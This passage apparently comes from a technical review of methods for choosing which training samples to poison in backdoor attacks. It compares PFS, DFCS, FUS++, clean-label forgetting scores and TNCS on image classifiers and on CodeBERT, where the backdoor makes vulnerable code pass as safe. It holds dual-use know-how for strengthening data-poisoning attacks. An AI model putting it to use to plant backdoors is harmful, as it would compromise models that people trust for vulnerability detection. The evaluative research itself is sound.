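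Selection on CIFAR-10 took 17 seconds with PFS and 9,150 seconds with a 15-round FUS search. Including the time to train the feature extractor, PFS took 562 seconds, about 16 times faster than FUS. The attacker can reuse the extractor for another trigger but would have to repeat the FUS search. In the augmentation tests, an extractor trained on ImageNet also gave clear gains, so the attacker may not need to train one.

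PFS can also narrow the candidate set before a FUS search. In this combination, called FUS+PFS, the filter-and-refill loop draws its pools and replacements only from the shortlist of $mK$ images. FUS+PFS had the best result in 51 of the 54 CIFAR-10 settings. The researchers explain that PFS removes many inefficient samples in advance, so FUS searches through fewer of them. The combination takes about as much computation as FUS alone.

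The combination also produced the clearest failure under mismatched settings. In a CIFAR-100 test with the optimised trigger, the FUS search used cropping and flipping, while the VGG-16 victim used rotation. The combination reached 78.5% success, compared with 81.0% for random selection and 86.7% for FUS alone. It reached 99.9% or more against the same architecture when the victim used cropping, alone or with flipping, so an evaluator who tested only those settings would have missed the problem.

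### Covering the feature space

PFS relies on a random draw to keep the set diverse, but the draw can still pick several similar images. Each duplicate weakens a small set more than a large one. Distributional Feature Coverage Sample Selection (DFCS), which Yang and colleagues published in August 2026, deliberately selects varied images without scoring them individually.

DFCS first passes every image outside the target class through a public image encoder, DINOv3, and scales each feature vector $h_i$ to length 1. It then divides the vectors into exactly $K$ clusters with k-means, an algorithm that places $K$ centres so that the average squared distance to the nearest centre is small. From each cluster, it selects the real image closest to the centre. The aim is a low coverage error,

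$$\Delta(S) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{i \in C}\min_{s \in S}\|h_i - h_s\|^2,$$

which is the average squared distance from a candidate to the nearest selected image. The method needs no trigger, so an attacker can use the same selection with several triggers.

Yang and colleagues tested PFS and DFCS, both with the same encoder, in the same comparison as forgetting counts and RD. The table shows mean attack success for five of the seven methods.

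| Data set and trigger | Poisoned images | Random | FUS | RD | PFS | DFCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, patch | 20 | 81.2% | 86.1% | 91.1% | 85.7% | 98.3% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, patch | 150 | 83.8% | 86.0% | 89.5% | 83.4% | 93.8% |
| Imagenette, patch | 23 | 68.3% | 78.7% | 87.4% | 83.4% | 96.1% |
| CIFAR-10, blended | 20 | 87.3% | 88.4% | 92.8% | 93.7% | 96.4% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, blended | 100 | 93.3% | 93.8% | 94.4% | 93.9% | 98.2% |
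| Imagenette, blended | 94 | 86.3% | 92.6% | 91.7% | 89.5% | 95.0% |

DFCS came first in all six cases, 2.4 to 8.7 points ahead of the best alternative. Its lead over PFS, from 2.7 to 12.8 points, is the most informative comparison because both methods used the same features. FUS and RD relied on a scoring model trained for the task, so some of DFCS's lead over them may come from the encoder.

The table also includes cases where selection gained almost nothing over chance. On Tiny-ImageNet, PFS did no better than random selection with the patch and barely better with the blended trigger, where FUS gained only half a point. A fixed multiplier may be part of the problem for PFS. With $m = 10$ and a budget of 20, the shortlist contains only 200 images, fewer than the top 500 that had proved too uniform. But this can't be the whole explanation, since PFS gained 4.5 and 6.4 points on CIFAR-10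 with the same budget.

DFCS took 21 seconds on CIFAR-10, about half as long as PFS. The only faster methods there were random selection and a score based on the fine detail in each image. That score took 2 seconds, but it averaged 87.8% success over the six cases, against 96.3% for DFCS.

### Spread, typical images and outliers

Control experiments with 20 poisoned CIFAR-10 images and the patch trigger help explain the gain. Random sets with the same class proportions as the DFCS set were 11.0 points less successful than DFCS, and sets with one random image from each DFCS cluster were 7.4 points less successful. Running the clustering separately within each class reduced success by only 1.4 points.

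Spreading the images over the clusters therefore accounts for only part of the advantage. Moving from class-matched random sets to one random image per cluster added 3.6 points, and choosing the most typical image in each cluster instead of a random one added another 7.4. This fits poorly with the idea that an attacker should look for the hardest images. With so few samples, it may matter more that each poisoned image resembles many test images.

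Maximizing spread can also reduce attack success. The k-center method, another control, chooses images so that every candidate is close to a selected one, which pushes some choices towards outliers. Its mean success was about 51%, far below the 81.2% of random selection. The k-center set represents the data badly because some of its images are too unusual, while the top 500 by similarity do so because they are too alike.

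Yang and colleagues also give a mathematical reason for coverage. They approximate the effect $A_i$ of poisoning image $i$ by how far one small training step moves the model towards the target on a given triggered input. If this effect changes gradually across the feature space, then

$$\left|\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{i \in C} A_i - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{s \in S} A_s\right| \leq L\sqrt{\Delta(S)} + M\,\Gamma(S).$$

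Here $L$ bounds how quickly the effect changes with the features, and $M$ bounds the size of a selected image's effect. $\Gamma(S)$ is large when some selected images represent many more candidates than others, even though each appears once in the training data. Good coverage thus makes the poison set behave like a small copy of the entire candidate set.

Matching the average effect of all candidates is a modest goal, since random sets also do so on average over many draws. The bound explains why a DFCS set should deviate less from that average on each test input. Smaller deviations can raise attack success, because a random set may fall just short on some inputs and exceed what is needed on others. The bound doesn't explain a higher average effect. Redundancy between similar images could also contribute to the gain, but adding up individual effects doesn't account for it.

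Yang and colleagues' measurements for checking the bound have a similar limitation. Across eleven selection methods, coverage error had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the corresponding error in the approximated effect. This correlation supports the link between coverage and the approximation but doesn't test whether the approximation predicts attack success.

With 20 poisoned CIFAR-10 images and the patch, DFCS achieved success rates of 97.4% to 99.2% against three convolutional networks and 89.7% against a transformer-based one. Its success rate was 92.6% to 98.3% against victims trained with SGD, but only 86.3% to 91.8% with Adam. Mean success remained at 95.5% or higher when any of four other encoders replaced DINOv3. The researchers varied the budget only between 17 and 20 images in this test, so it provides little evidence about sets of several hundred, where a random draw already covers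 more of the feature space.

DFCS does not rank images. If the attacker can use 21 images instead of 20, k-means may redraw all the clusters, and the best 21 may not include all of the previous 20. A search that adds or replaces images one at a time by score cannot change the selection this much in one step.

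## Narrowing the candidates by loss curvature

FUS++ keeps the filter-and-refill loop that PFS and DFCS replace, but is meant to shorten it. Li and colleagues introduced FUS++ in October 2023 in their extended version of the FUS paper. The method ranks all candidates by how much the trigger changes the slope of the loss, then runs the loop only on those with the smallest changes.

### The number of samples to score

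In greedy selection, the attacker scores $K'$ samples and keeps the best $K$. Li and colleagues describe a dilemma in choosing $K'$. A small $K'$ leaves most candidates unexamined, but a large $K'$ distorts the scores because more samples are never forgotten, as Xia and colleagues found.

FUS sets $K' = K$ and repeats the round, but each round can score only the samples in the pool. The curvature score in FUS++ also works for samples outside the pool. The attacker trains one network on the clean data and a pool of $K$ poisoned samples, then uses it to score all 50,000 images without raising the poisoning ratio.

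### Three scores and three schedules

Within the loop, Li and colleagues allow three scores. Two are for classifiers: the forgetting count and the finished network's probability for the target label, which they call the confidence score. A regression model predicts a number such as an age, so it has no correct class to forget. For this case they add up every rise in a sample's loss from one epoch to the next:

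$$M(x) = \sum_{s=1}^{E-1} \max\left(0,\; L_{s+1}(x) - L_s(x)\right).$$

They call this the loss swing. If a sample's loss over five epochs is 4, 1, 3, 2 and 2.5, it rises by 2 and later by 0.5, so its loss swing is 2 + 0.5 = 2.5.

The printed algorithm always discards the samples with the lowest scores. If the score is the network's confidence, this would remove the hardest samples and keep the easiest, whereas scoring by forgetting counts does the opposite. Selection by confidence still beat random selection by 1.9 to 4.3 percentage points. Either the experiments discarded the highest-confidence samples instead, or confidently classified samples are more useful than the forgetting experiments suggest.

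Li and colleagues also describe the filtration ratio $\alpha$ both as the fraction of the pool that the attacker keeps and, in the algorithm, as the fraction that the attacker removes. It must be the fraction removed, because the loop adds $\alpha K$ new samples in each round. If it also kept only $\alpha K$, the pool would have $2\alpha K$ members, which equals $K$ only at $\alpha = 0.5$. At $\alpha = 0.1$, a pool of 500 would shrink to 100.

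The ratio $\alpha$ can stay fixed or fall over the $N$ rounds. In round $n$, the linear schedule uses $\alpha = 0.5 - 0.4\,n/N$ and the exponential schedule uses $\alpha = 0.1^{n/N}$. Both reach 0.1 in the last round. The loop as printed refills the pool after the last cut, so a tenth of the returned set (50 samples out of 500) is unscored.

The table compares the schedules for 15 rounds and a pool of 500. The sample counts follow from the algorithm, and the success rates are means over the 16 combinations of network and training settings. Random selection reached 87.1%.

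| Schedule | $\alpha$, first to last round | Samples scored (at most) | Unscored samples returned | Success with forgetting counts | Success with confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.3 | 2,600 | 150 | 92.1% | 90.9% |
| Fixed | 0.5 | 4,000 | 250 | 91.6% | 89.0% |
| Linear | 0.47 to 0.10 | 2,600 | 50 | 92.3% | 91.0% |
| Exponential | 0.86 to 0.10 | 3,160 | 50 | 91.6% | 91.4% |

The linear schedule and the fixed ratio of 0.3 score equally many samples, but the linear schedule returns 100 fewer unscored ones. This difference raised mean success by only 0.2 points with forgetting counts and 0.1 with confidence, probably because the late cuts remove too few samples. Under the linear schedule, the loop adds 63 random samples in round 14 and removes only 50 from the whole pool in round 15, so many of the new samples stay in the pool regardless of their quality.

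### Curvature in the direction of the trigger

The curvature score uses the input gradient, which describes how the loss changes when the pixels change, whereas training uses the gradient with respect to the network's parameters. The loss is nearly linear between two nearby images if the input gradient is almost the same at both, and curves sharply if the gradient changes a lot.

The matrix of second derivatives, the Hessian $H$, describes this curvature in full. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 pixel values, it has more than nine million entries, so Li and colleagues avoid computing it. They start from an identity for the sum of its squared eigenvalues, a measure of total curvature:

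$$\sum_i \lambda_i^2 = \mathbb{E}_z\left[\|Hz\|^2\right],$$

where each entry of the vector $z$ is $+1$ or $-1$ at random. The product $Hz$ doesn't require the matrix itself, because for a small step $h$,

$$Hz \approx \frac{\nabla_x L(x + hz) - \nabla_x L(x)}{h}.$$

Li and colleagues then replace the random vector with the trigger $k$ and set $h = 1$, which gives

$$\gamma(x) = \left\|\nabla_x L(x + k) - \nabla_x L(x)\right\|.$$

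The score takes two gradient computations per image. Because it uses the trigger in place of a random $z$, it measures the curvature in the trigger's direction instead of sampling all directions. Suppose an image has two pixels and its Hessian has 3 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The total curvature is $3^2 + 1^2 = 10$. A trigger that adds 1 to the first pixel gives $\gamma = 3$, and one that adds 1 to the second gives $\gamma = 1$.

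With $h = 1$ the step is also no longer small, so $\gamma$ reflects the average curvature along the whole path from the clean image to the triggered one, and also depends on the path's length. In the blended attack that Li and colleagues mostly use, the triggered image is a weighted average of the original and a second picture, so an original that already resembles the second picture changes less. If the attacker applies the formula to these pairs, a low score can result from either a smooth loss or a small change to the image. In the second case, the score would be similar to the PFS score.

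### A shortlist and one round of the loop

The 500 images that FUS selected tended to have lower curvature than 500 random images, so Li and colleagues tried selecting images directly by curvature, averaging five runs for each set. Poisoning the 500 images with the lowest curvature worked better than poisoning the 500 with the highest, but both sets did worse than a random one. Drawing 500 at random from the 5,000 images with the lowest curvature worked better than both random selection and FUS.

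They attribute the failure of the lowest 500 to a lack of diversity, as the same group did for the top of the PFS ranking. They also varied $\beta$, which sets the shortlist length at $\beta K$ images. Attack success rose with $\beta$ and then fell, and they chose $\beta = 10$. According to the paper, $\beta = 90$ amounts to random selection. With 500 poisoned images, $\beta = 90$ gives a shortlist of 45,000, which is the number of images outside the target class. The experiments therefore apparently excluded the target class, although the printed algorithm includes it.

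FUS++ combines the shortlist with the loop. With the recommended $N = 2$, it works as follows.

1. The attacker trains a network on the clean data and 500 random poisoned images.
2. The attacker uses this network to compute $\gamma$ for all candidates and shortlists the 5,000 with the lowest values.
3. The attacker draws a new pool of 500 from the shortlist, trains a second network on it and counts forgetting events.
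4. The attacker discards the 50 images with the lowest counts and draws 50 replacements.

The first of the two iterations builds the shortlist, so the loop runs only once. The search takes two training runs, compared with 15 for FUS. Li and colleagues found that further rounds slightly lowered attack success.

The loop now does very little, although they present the shortlist as making it more efficient. The linear schedule gives $\alpha = 0.1$ in its last round, the only round here, so selection by forgetting counts changes at most a tenth of the poison set. Most of the gain over random selection probably comes from the shortlist. If the forgetting ranking still distinguished good samples from bad ones within the shortlist, more rounds should have helped. More rounds did help in the group's PFS experiments, where a full FUS search within the similarity shortlist gave the best results in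 almost every setting.

### Results on images, text, audio and faces

Li and colleagues summarise the benefit of FUS++ by comparing it with random selection on CIFAR-10 at a poisoning ratio of 0.01. Averaged over the 16 settings, the attack success rate was 0.923 with FUS++ and 0.871 with random selection. But plain FUS with the linear schedule also reached 0.923, so FUS++ saves computation but does not improve on plain FUS by this measure.

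The overall means were equal, but which method did better depended on the victim's architecture. Against the eight victims with VGG networks, the same family as the VGG-13 scoring model, FUS averaged 91.8% and FUS++ 91.0%. Against the eight with ResNet-18 or PreAct-ResNet-18, FUS averaged 92.9% and FUS++ 93.5%. PFS also showed FUS doing best when the victim resembled its scoring model. A 15-round search may adapt the set to one kind of network more than a shortlist and a random draw would.

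The victim's optimiser mattered more. FUS++ beat random selection by an average of 7.2 points when the victim was trained with SGD and 3.2 points when it was trained with Adam. In one Adam setting, FUS++ did slightly worse than random selection (89.1% vs. 89.6%). Li and colleagues acknowledge that FUS++ has difficulties when the ratio is low and the victim's optimiser differs from the attacker's.

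Mean success also fell more for FUS++ than for FUS when the attacker had only a quarter of the training data. FUS++ reached between 88% and 89%, compared with 89.7% for FUS. One reason may be that the shortlist has a fixed length of 5,000. A quarter of CIFAR-10 contains 12,500 images, so the shortlist excludes far fewer poor candidates than it does with the full data. With half of the data, FUS++ still reached 92.1%, compared with 90.7% for FUS.

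When the attacker knew the victim's settings, FUS and FUS++ beat random selection by about 3 to 7 points on CIFAR-10, 4 to 10 on CIFAR-100 and 3 to 5 on ImageNet-10. FUS++ matched the best random result with 50% to 65% fewer samples. Without that knowledge, it needed about 20% to 60% fewer.

The gains varied greatly on other kinds of data. For text, Li and colleagues used AG News, a collection of news articles in four categories, and inserted a single word as the trigger. FUS++ beat random selection by only 0.8 to 1.2 points. The curvature formula also needs some adaptation for text, because a word can't be added to a sentence the way pixel values can be added to an image.

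The audio data came from ESC-50, which contains 2,000 recordings of environmental sounds in 50 classes. In the age experiment, the backdoor was meant to make a network estimate the age of every triggered face as 20. The measure is the root-mean-square distance of these estimates from 20, so lower values mean a stronger backdoor.

| Task and poisoning ratio | Random | FUS | FUS++ |
|---|---|---|---|
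| Audio, 6% | 77.0% | 78.3% | 80.1% |
| Audio, 8% | 79.2% | 80.9% | 81.7% |
| Age, 1% | 3.66 years | 2.38 years | 2.03 years |
| Age, 2% | 2.28 years | 1.74 years | 1.51 years |

Selection helped most in the age experiment. With 1% of the data poisoned, FUS++ produced a stronger backdoor than random selection did with 2%. The loop can therefore use the loss swing to rank candidates even when a task has no classes or forgetting events.

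### How the ranking depends on the trigger

The curvature formula contains the trigger, so changing the trigger can reverse the order of two images. In the two-pixel example, suppose the first image's Hessian has 3 and 1 on its diagonal and the second image's has 1 and 2. A trigger on the first pixel gives the images scores of 3 and 1, respectively. A trigger on the second pixel gives them scores of 1 and 2, reversing their order.

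Forgetting counts also depend on the trigger, as Li and colleagues found when they searched with one blended picture and attacked with another. They expect poisoning sets to transfer best between similar triggers. But similarity is symmetric, so it can't be the whole explanation if two pictures transfer well in one direction and poorly in the other. Some triggers may select images that help almost any backdoor, while others select images that help only when the attack uses the same trigger.

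Rankings that are stable across pools may therefore still change across triggers. An evaluator who reuses a poison set with a new trigger may underestimate how strong an attack designed for that trigger would be.

### Clean-label selection

Choosing hard samples makes the most sense when the attacker keeps the labels correct, because the network can already predict a typical target-class image's label from its features. *Wicked Oddities* (2024) reports higher attack success when the attacker poisons target-class images that are hard for the network to classify. The paper ranks images by applying the RD score's formula to their true labels.

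The same problem arises with other kinds of data. *Boosting Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks on Graph Classification* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) attributes the weakness of clean-label attacks on graphs to the rich structure of the target class, which overshadows the trigger. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) argues that random selection has been sufficient for text attacks that change labels but can be improved on for those that don't.

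In 2023, Gao and colleagues proposed selecting hard target-class samples to poison when attacking image classifiers. They scored difficulty by loss, gradient norm or number of forgetting events, as described in *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2025). The attacker trains a model on clean data, ranks the target-class samples by one of these scores and poisons the top $K$.

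Li and colleagues regard this greedy method as a one-round case of FUS. The selection step is the same, but the greedy method avoids the dilemma over $K'$. The target-class images are already in the clean training data with their correct labels, so one ordinary training run is enough to score all 5,000 without adding a poisoned sample, and there is no pool to affect the ranking. Toneva and colleagues also found that forgetting counts on clean data agree well between random seeds. Taking the top 500 still keeps a tenth of the candidates, the same share as the shortlists in PFS and FUS++, which may limit the loss of diversity.

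The table shows attack success on CIFAR-10 when Wu, Sun and colleagues poisoned 500 target-class images. The last column gives the best of four scores they developed.

| Trigger | Random | Loss | Gradient length | Forgetting events | Best new score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 37.2% | 52.7% | 52.6% | 71.7% | 82.1% |
| Blended picture | 53.4% | 59.4% | 58.5% | 71.1% | 84.9% |
| Fewer colour levels, one channel | 1.4% | 28.0% | 38.3% | 74.4% | 82.5% |
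| Fewer colour levels, all channels | 1.2% | 47.9% | 53.3% | 78.1% | 83.9% |

These gains are far larger than those on CIFAR-10 when the attacker changes labels. In the last two rows, an evaluator who tested only random sets would conclude that the attack does not work, but a single ranking by forgetting events raises the success rate above 70%.

Li and colleagues also tested FUS++ in a clean-label attack at a ratio of 0.01 and report gains of 7 to 17 points over random selection. Their default settings cannot easily explain these gains. With 500 poisoned images and $\beta = 10$, the shortlist can hold 5,000 images, enough for the entire target class, so the curvature score excludes no images. The single round also replaces only 50 samples. The experiment probably used other settings that the paper does not report.

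### Choosing samples and triggers together

The new scores by Wu, Sun and colleagues take into account which class the network confuses an image with. Let $e_m(x)$ be the number of times the network forgets image $x$ by assigning it to class $m$, and $n_m$ the total of these events over the target class. The score is

$$s(x) = \sum_m w_m\, e_m(x), \qquad w_m = 1 - \frac{g(n_m)}{\sum_j g(n_j)}.$$

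The function $g$ determines how much more a rare confusion counts than a common one. The choices tried for $g$ were $\log(1+n)$, $n$, $n^2$ and an exponential.

Suppose the network mistakes airplanes for ships 600 times, for birds 300 times and for trucks 100 times. With $g(n) = n$, the weights are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. An airplane that it forgets three times as a ship scores 1.2, and one that it forgets twice as a truck scores 1.8. With the logarithm, the scores are about 1.9 and 1.4, which reverses the order. Wu, Sun and colleagues call the added factor category diversity, but an image can score highly even if the network always confuses it with the same rare class.

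They choose $g$ according to the trigger. With blended triggers of four sizes, $n^2$ worked best for the two larger ones and $n$ for the two smaller ones. They conclude that category diversity matters more for larger triggers. The evidence is weak, because the advantage over plain forgetting counts was 14.4 points for the largest trigger but only 3.9 to 4.5 points for the other three, with no clear trend among them.

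The results with the patch trigger suggest considerable noise. Success was 82.1% with the logarithm, 68.7% with $n$ and 78.8% with $n^2$. The argument doesn't explain why $n$, the middle setting, should do worst, and the tables don't include the spread between runs. Picking the best of four functions for each trigger after seeing the results therefore probably overstates the gain. Still, the new scores beat forgetting counts in most comparisons, including those where the scoring model and the victim had different architectures.

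The success rate also depends heavily on the target class. Wu, Sun and colleagues tested nine CIFAR-100 target classes, each time poisoning 100 images of the class with the patch trigger. Selecting images by forgetting counts gave success rates from 38.8% to 93.2%. The version with $g(n) = n$ did better for eight of the nine classes, but its success rates still ranged from 46.6% to 96.3%.

They then applied the same scores to an attack that changes labels. With 25 poisoned CIFAR-100 images and the patch trigger, random selection reached 69.3%, the version with $g(n) = n$ reached 27.6%, and forgetting counts reached 7.0%. With 50 images, random selection still led by 26 points. They attribute this to the changed label, which already makes any image hard to learn, so the attacker gains nothing by looking for hard ones. That explains why the scores did not help, but not why forgetting counts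 fell more than 60 points below random selection.

The loss may come from poisoning outliers. An image that a network keeps misclassifying in ordinary training is often unusual, and the network may learn little from 25 such images about how the trigger works on typical ones. This would fit the experiments by Yang and colleagues, in which typical images did best at small budgets. FUS also selects by forgetting events but does well with changed labels. This is probably because it counts how often the network forgets the triggered image with its new label, which measures how the image and the trigger work together.

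## One search loop, different scores: code models

Lee and colleagues put several published scores and a new one into the same filter-and-refill loop, so that they could compare the scores without also changing the number of rounds, the shortlist or the training time. They also moved from images to models of source code, which as far as they know no earlier selection study had done. *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code* (Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi, 2020) had already shown that backdoors are easy to plant in such models with poisoned training data.

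The main victim model is CodeBERT, a network pretrained on code and text. In defect detection, it predicts whether a program contains a vulnerability, and the backdoor makes it classify vulnerable programs as safe. In clone detection, it predicts whether two functions do the same thing, and the backdoor makes it classify matching functions as different. In code repair, CodeBERT and an added decoder generate a corrected version of a faulty function, and the backdoor makes them output a single predetermined, faulty patch.

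Every trigger has to leave the program working as before. Three of the five insert a statement that has no effect. One of these statements sits behind a condition that is never true, another is an assertion that always holds, and a grammar generates the third anew for each sample. Of the other two triggers, one renames a function and the other rewrites a number as an equivalent expression.

### Separating the trigger from the rest of the sample

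Lee and colleagues object that RD mixes the effect of the trigger with that of the sample's own content, and they extend this objection to most other scores. A program can have a high RD score because the model still has much to learn from the trigger, or because the program is so obviously vulnerable that the model is unlikely to label it "safe" even with the trigger. Forgetting counts have the same ambiguity, since a model may keep forgetting a program because it is hard to classify. PFS isolates the trigger's effect by comparing each sample with and without the trigger, but it doesn't measure whether the trigger moves the model towards the target.

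Trigger-neutralized counterfactual scoring (TNCS) measures how much the scoring model's support for the target changes when the attacker suppresses the trigger. Let $\tau(x)$ be the triggered program, $\nu(x)$ the same program with the trigger neutralized, and $p$ the probability from the scoring model. For classification, the score is

$$s(x) = \left|\log p(t \mid \tau(x)) - \log p(t \mid \nu(x))\right|.$$

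Suppose the model gives one program a target probability of 0.10 with the trigger and 0.09 without it, and gives a second program 0.60 and 0.20. The RD scores are 1.27 and 0.57, so RD ranks the first program higher. The TNCS scores are 0.11 and 1.10, which reverses the order. The highest RD scores go to programs for which the model still rejects the target, and the highest TNCS scores to those for which the trigger already changes the model's answer.

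For code repair, the target is a sequence of tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$. Lee and colleagues replace the log-probability of a label with the average log-probability of these tokens, giving the model the correct earlier tokens at each step:

$$\ell(x') = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \log p(t_j \mid x', t_1, \dots, t_{j-1}), \qquad s(x) = \left|\ell(\tau(x)) - \ell(\nu(x))\right|.$$

To neutralize an inserted statement, they replace it with the same number of placeholder tokens. Deleting it would shift every later token, and the score would include the effect of that shift. For the other two triggers, they substitute a harmless name or expression.

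Lee and colleagues justify TNCS by starting from the difference between the training gradients of the triggered and neutralized programs. They use the same shortcut as for RD to reduce it to $p(t \mid \tau(x)) - p(t \mid \nu(x))$, then take logarithms for better resolution near 0 and 1. The logarithm changes the ranking. A rise from 0.01 to 0.05 scores 1.61, while a rise from 0.4 to 0.8 scores only 0.69, although the second difference is ten times as large. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they never measure how much of a gradient comes from the trigger and how much from the rest of the sample.

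They did test whether the score responds to the trigger. On a poisoned model, masking an inserted trigger changed the output 13 to 52 times as much as masking a random stretch of code of the same length. On a model trained without poison, masking the trigger had 15 to 25 times less effect. The score therefore mostly measures a learned backdoor rather than disruption from the placeholders, and it depends on how well the model has learned the trigger from the current pool.

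### BAGS and HFE

The comparison leaves out two published scores, the backdoor gradient score (BAGS) and high-frequency energy (HFE).

Han, Wu and colleagues, in *Backdooring Multimodal Learning*, developed BAGS for models that combine inputs such as images and questions. It corrects a weakness of gradient length, which ignores direction. If $g(x)$ is the gradient of a poisoned sample and $\bar u$ the average of all the pool's gradients after scaling each to length 1, the score for a single type of input is

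$$b(x) = \frac{g(x) \cdot \bar u}{\|\bar u\|}.$$

A sample scores highly if it moves the parameters strongly in the same direction as the pool does overall. When there are several types of input, BAGS adds up one such term for each, weighted by how well a backdoor works through that type alone.

Changing the pool can reverse a BAGS ranking even if no sample's gradient changes. For example, two samples with gradients $(3, 4)$ and $(5, 0)$ score 3 and 5 if the pool's average gradient points along the first axis, but 4 and 0 if it points along the second.

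Han and colleagues used BAGS in the filter-and-refill loop and averaged each score over ten training runs, which should remove much of the seed noise. In answering questions about pictures, with 0.006% of the data poisoned, attack success was 94.4% with BAGS, 88.2% with random selection and 87.7% with forgetting counts. In speech recognition from sound and lip movements, with 0.05% of the data poisoned, BAGS reached 93.3%. Its gain over random selection in speech recognition is unclear because the paper reports both 88.2% and 91.2% for random selection in what appears to be the same setting.

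Lee and colleagues excluded BAGS because its formula concerns interactions between types of input, but Han and colleagues state that it also works for a single type, where it reduces to the formula above. BAGS would have been a useful comparison for TNCS. Because all the poisoned samples share the trigger, the average gradient probably reflects the trigger more than any one sample's content, so BAGS may also partly separate the trigger from the content.

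HFE measures how much the trigger changes an image's fine detail, and needs no training. In the comparison by Yang and colleagues, it beat random selection in all six cases, by 0.6 to 16.2 points. HFE favours images that the trigger changes a lot, while PFS favours images whose features the trigger changes little. Code has no direct equivalent of fine detail, so HFE does not apply to it.

### What the comparison holds fixed

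Within each task, all methods use the same victim, trigger, number of poisoned samples and clean data. FUS, FUS++, RD and TNCS run for ten rounds and start with a filtration ratio of 0.3. PFS instead shortlists samples by similarity and draws from the shortlist at random, so its results reflect both a different score and a different search.

The four methods differ in more than their scores. FUS and FUS++ train the scoring model fully in every round, while RD and TNCS train it for one epoch. FUS++ also adds its curvature shortlist. It runs for ten rounds here, although Li and colleagues recommended two.

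The filtration ratio may differ too. TNCS multiplies it by 0.93 after each round. Lee and colleagues write that all methods with such a decay use this schedule, but they don't specify which methods those are. The original versions of FUS and RD kept the ratio constant. With rewritten constants as the trigger and 0.3% of the defect-detection data poisoned, TNCS reached 67.8% with the decay and 62.9% without it, while RD reached 60.7%. If RD ran without the decay, the schedule could account for about 5 points of the 7-point gap between RD and TNCS.

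The printed loop again refills the pool after the last cut, so some programs in the poison set are not scored for the final ranking. For defect detection at a poisoning ratio of 0.1%, TNCS leaves 3 of the 21 programs unscored. With a constant ratio of 0.3, it would leave 6 unscored.

### Results on defect detection

CodeBERT is only about 63% accurate on clean defect-detection data. Even an unpoisoned model classifies more than half of the triggered vulnerable programs as safe, so attack success has to be compared with that baseline. The table gives attack success in percent at a ratio of 0.1%, with standard deviations in brackets. Random selection was run five times and each other method three times.

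| Trigger | Unpoisoned | Random | FUS | FUS++ | RD | PFS | TNCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False condition | 56.7 (0.1) | 60.6 (7.0) | 67.4 (3.7) | 64.0 (6.7) | 68.1 (3.9) | 65.1 (2.0) | 70.7 (5.0) |
| Generated statement | 55.8 (1.9) | 58.3 (9.5) | 70.7 (4.0) | 66.7 (4.0) | 65.4 (4.8) | 60.0 (9.5) | 73.9 (6.3) |
| Assertion | 50.8 (2.7) | 57.4 (7.1) | 58.8 (2.2) | 60.1 (1.0) | 56.5 (2.6) | 57.1 (3.0) | 61.1 (4.0) |
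| Renamed function | 63.4 (6.0) | 89.2 (3.8) | 89.2 (3.7) | 87.7 (8.3) | 90.2 (4.7) | 87.9 (7.1) | 92.8 (2.4) |
| Rewritten constant | 58.1 (1.0) | 53.8 (5.7) | 58.4 (1.3) | 56.2 (2.5) | 55.6 (4.3) | 54.9 (2.3) | 61.3 (4.5) |

With the false condition, TNCS reaches 70.7%, 14.0 points above the unpoisoned model, while random selection gains 3.9 points. Poisoning with the 21 selected programs makes the model miss about a third of the vulnerable programs that the unpoisoned model would have caught.

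TNCS ranks first with all five triggers, but it leads the runner-up by only 1.0 to 3.2 points, always less than the larger of the two standard deviations, so no single row shows that it is better. Still, ranking first among six methods all five times would be very unlikely by chance, so the overall advantage at this ratio is probably real, though it may come partly from the schedule rather than entirely from the score.

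Across all three ratios, TNCS has the best result in nine of fifteen settings, including one tie. It compares less favourably when results are averaged over the five triggers.

| Ratio | Random | FUS | FUS++ | RD | PFS | TNCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 93.1% | 93.1% | 92.7% | 93.8% | 84.0% | 96.1% |
| 0.3% | 82.9% | 84.6% | 86.0% | 84.3% | 75.7% | 84.8% |
| 0.1% | 63.8% | 68.9% | 66.9% | 67.2% | 65.0% | 72.0% |

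At 0.3%, FUS++ has the highest average, and TNCS does about as well as FUS and RD. TNCS falls behind FUS++ largely because of one poor result with the assertion, where it reached 71.9% and random selection reached 84.3%. Lee and colleagues note that success varied a great deal between runs in that setting. At 0.5%, most of TNCS's lead comes from rewritten constants, where it reached 87.2%, random selection 84.5% and every other score 75.0% or less.

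Forgetting counts do better here than the paper's explanation suggests. In the pools at 0.5%, no program had more than two forgetting events, and at most 4.8% had two. With renamed functions, 96.4% had none. Lee and colleagues attribute this to short training, since a pretrained code model converges within three to five epochs, and conclude that FUS becomes close to random selection. Han and colleagues had found the same problem in models that answer questions about pictures, where 99.2% of the counts were 0 or 1.

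This fits the average at 0.5%, where FUS only equals random selection. But at 0.1%, FUS beats random selection by 5.1 points and is second only to TNCS. Smaller pools may make the trigger harder to learn and so cause more forgetting, as in the experiments by Xia and colleagues. The ranking may therefore have separated samples better at 0.1%, but Lee and colleagues report the forgetting counts only for the largest pools.

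FUS also took much longer. Its search required about 4.3 hours, compared with 56 minutes for RD or TNCS and 6 minutes for PFS.

### Results on clone detection

On clone detection, an unpoisoned model labels only about 8% of triggered clones as different, so a working backdoor is easier to recognise. Lee and colleagues left out FUS and FUS++ here because they thought fully training the scoring model would take too much computation. The table shows success in percent at the lowest ratio tested for each trigger.

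| Trigger | Ratio | Random | RD | PFS | TNCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False condition | 0.10% | 60.2 (38.4) | 36.3 (22.8) | 99.3 (0.6) | 93.6 (10.6) |
| Generated statement | 0.15% | 54.5 (45.2) | 8.2 (1.0) | 98.6 (1.0) | 91.5 (8.2) |
| Assertion | 0.17% | 39.0 (43.1) | 37.2 (52.7) | 100.0 (0.0) | 100.0 (0.1) |
| Renamed function | 0.07% | 22.7 (31.1) | 8.1 (1.1) | 62.9 (30.3) | 77.5 (20.0) |
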